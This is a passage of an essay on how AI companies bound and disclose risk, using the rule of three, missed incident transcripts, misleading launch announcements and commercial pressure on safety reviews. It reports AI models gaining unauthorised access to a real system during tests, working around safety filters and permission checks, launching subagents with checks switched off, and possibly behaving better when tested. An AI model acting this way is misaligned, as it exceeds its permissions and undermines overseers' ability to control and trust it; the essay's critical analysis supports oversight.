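(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this result the rule of three. With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 100, and with 3,000 it is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the company would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. The rate may be far lower, even zero, but the company can't tell that from the test.

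To bring the bound down to one in a million, a company would need three million clean runs. In the worst case, where a single failure would kill everyone, the failure rate would have to be below 1 in 8 billion for one run to cause less than one expected death. Showing that by testing would take 24 billion clean runs. Nobody could do this, and if the failure rate were any higher, the tests might cause the catastrophe.

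The rule also assumes that the company notices every failure. If it notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents of unauthorised access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When METR took reassurance from that model's public record in the spring, nobody had noticed that an early version had already broken into a real system during a test. METR would surely have wanted to know this, although it was writing about public use and the test lacked the usual safeguards.

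Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In the rule of three, n should include only runs in which the failure could have happened, so using 481 million would be a mistake. A model needs internet access to break into someone's system over the internet, and an automated scan for signs of that access picked out only 9.2 million of the transcripts for closer review.

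The test conditions must also resemble real use. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean record gives a bound on its behaviour in tests, but perhaps not in real use.

A low failure rate can still produce many failures. Anthropic's monitors caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very occasionally, launching subagents with the permission checks switched off. By launching those subagents, the model extended its own autonomy without any developer deciding to allow it. All these behaviors together occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored responses, and Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish its user's task and had no goal of its own. But at that rate, a service that produced ten million responses a day could have up to a thousand such cases daily.

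### Two announcements of the same step

In April 2026 Codex gained the ability to schedule its own future work and continue overnight. Suppose that a company is about to give a similar agent this freedom. It has tried 600 overnight runs and found no case in which the agent did something it wasn't allowed to do. The rule of three gives an upper bound of

3/600 = 0.5 per cent.

If 100,000 customers each used the feature once a night, there could be as many as 500 unauthorised actions every night. The company could announce the step like this:

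> We tested overnight work extensively and found no new risks. It is a negligible change from what our agent already does.

The first sentence could be literally true. The second invites customers to treat a clean test as proof that the danger is small. It also takes as its baseline an agent that already had internet access, so it leaves out everything the company changed before this month. An honest announcement would be longer:

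> In 600 overnight runs we found no unauthorised actions. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200, or higher if we missed some. We learned very little from these runs about the risk of a catastrophe. Overnight work also comes on top of the internet access we allowed last year, and we have tested the two together only on ordinary office tasks. We are going ahead because we think the benefits are worth the risk, and we will withdraw the feature if we see serious failures.

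The company's marketing department would dislike this, but customers and regulators could respond by asking for more runs or different tasks, or by disputing whether the benefits are worth the risk. The company can defend a step without showing that it is negligible.

A developer can sometimes honestly call a step negligible. Suppose the agent works on a computer with no network connection and can only produce a list of suggested corrections to a company's holiday calendar, which an employee then reads. The company has good reason to think the agent couldn't do serious damage even if it tried. This reason depends on what the agent can reach, so the company doesn't need billions of runs without incident to support it. It does need evidence that the computer is cut off, since several of the incidents in 2026 began when somebody wrongly believed a model had no internet access. The claim would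 no longer be justified if the company let the agent make the corrections itself or connected it to a network.

### Lies, carelessness and sincere mistakes

In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work". A company can give a false account of its risk without lying, because lying requires believing that the statement is false. It may be careless, believing what it says without having made the checks it should have, or it may check properly and still be wrong.

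The short announcement above doesn't fit neatly under any of these. If the company chose the word "negligible" because it knew customers would take it as a statement about the danger, it is deceiving them even if it can defend every sentence.

Some mistakes are plainly innocent. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card originally gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section said "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in June. The error overstated the company's own estimate of the risk, so it can't have been an attempt to reassure anyone.

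The overlooked transcripts are harder to judge. Anthropic was trying to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent to search a large archive. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched far more widely and published what had gone wrong. The oversight looks like a sincere mistake, though a company that says it has found three incidents should also say how it looked for them.

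Another failure looks more like carelessness. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In August the company downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. If the people who wrote the February verdict believed the filters were on, they weren't lying. But the company could have checked at any time whether the filters were running, and the more easily a company could have discovered its error, the less its sincerity excuses it.

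Commercial interest can contribute to all of these, because a company with a lot of money at stake has a strong motive to find its next step acceptable. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A public statement criticising the company's risk-taking came out the day before and now has more than 1,000 signatories.

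Nobody has to lie for that motive to do damage. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 30 per cent chance of passing a certain review, and that managers find some reason to repeat the review whenever it fails. After five attempts, the chance that the model has passed at least once is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent.

The managers might sincerely believe each reason, perhaps that the first test was badly designed or that engineers had since fixed the fault. But they would probably have looked less hard for flaws in a test the model had passed.

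The record of 2026 doesn't show that commercial interest always wins. Anthropic raised its risk rating three months before it sold shares, although it thought its arguments probably supported a lower one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also has no plans to release an internal model that appears more powerful than its best public one. But Axios adds that the company wasn't slowing its development broadly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 eighteen days after publishing the higher rating, which suggests that little depended on the rating and that it may have been easier to raise for that reason.

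Outsiders can reduce the influence of commercial interest if they see the evidence before the company has chosen how to present it. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its systems from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Embedded assessors can find out how many times the company repeated a test and which earlier model it chose as the baseline.
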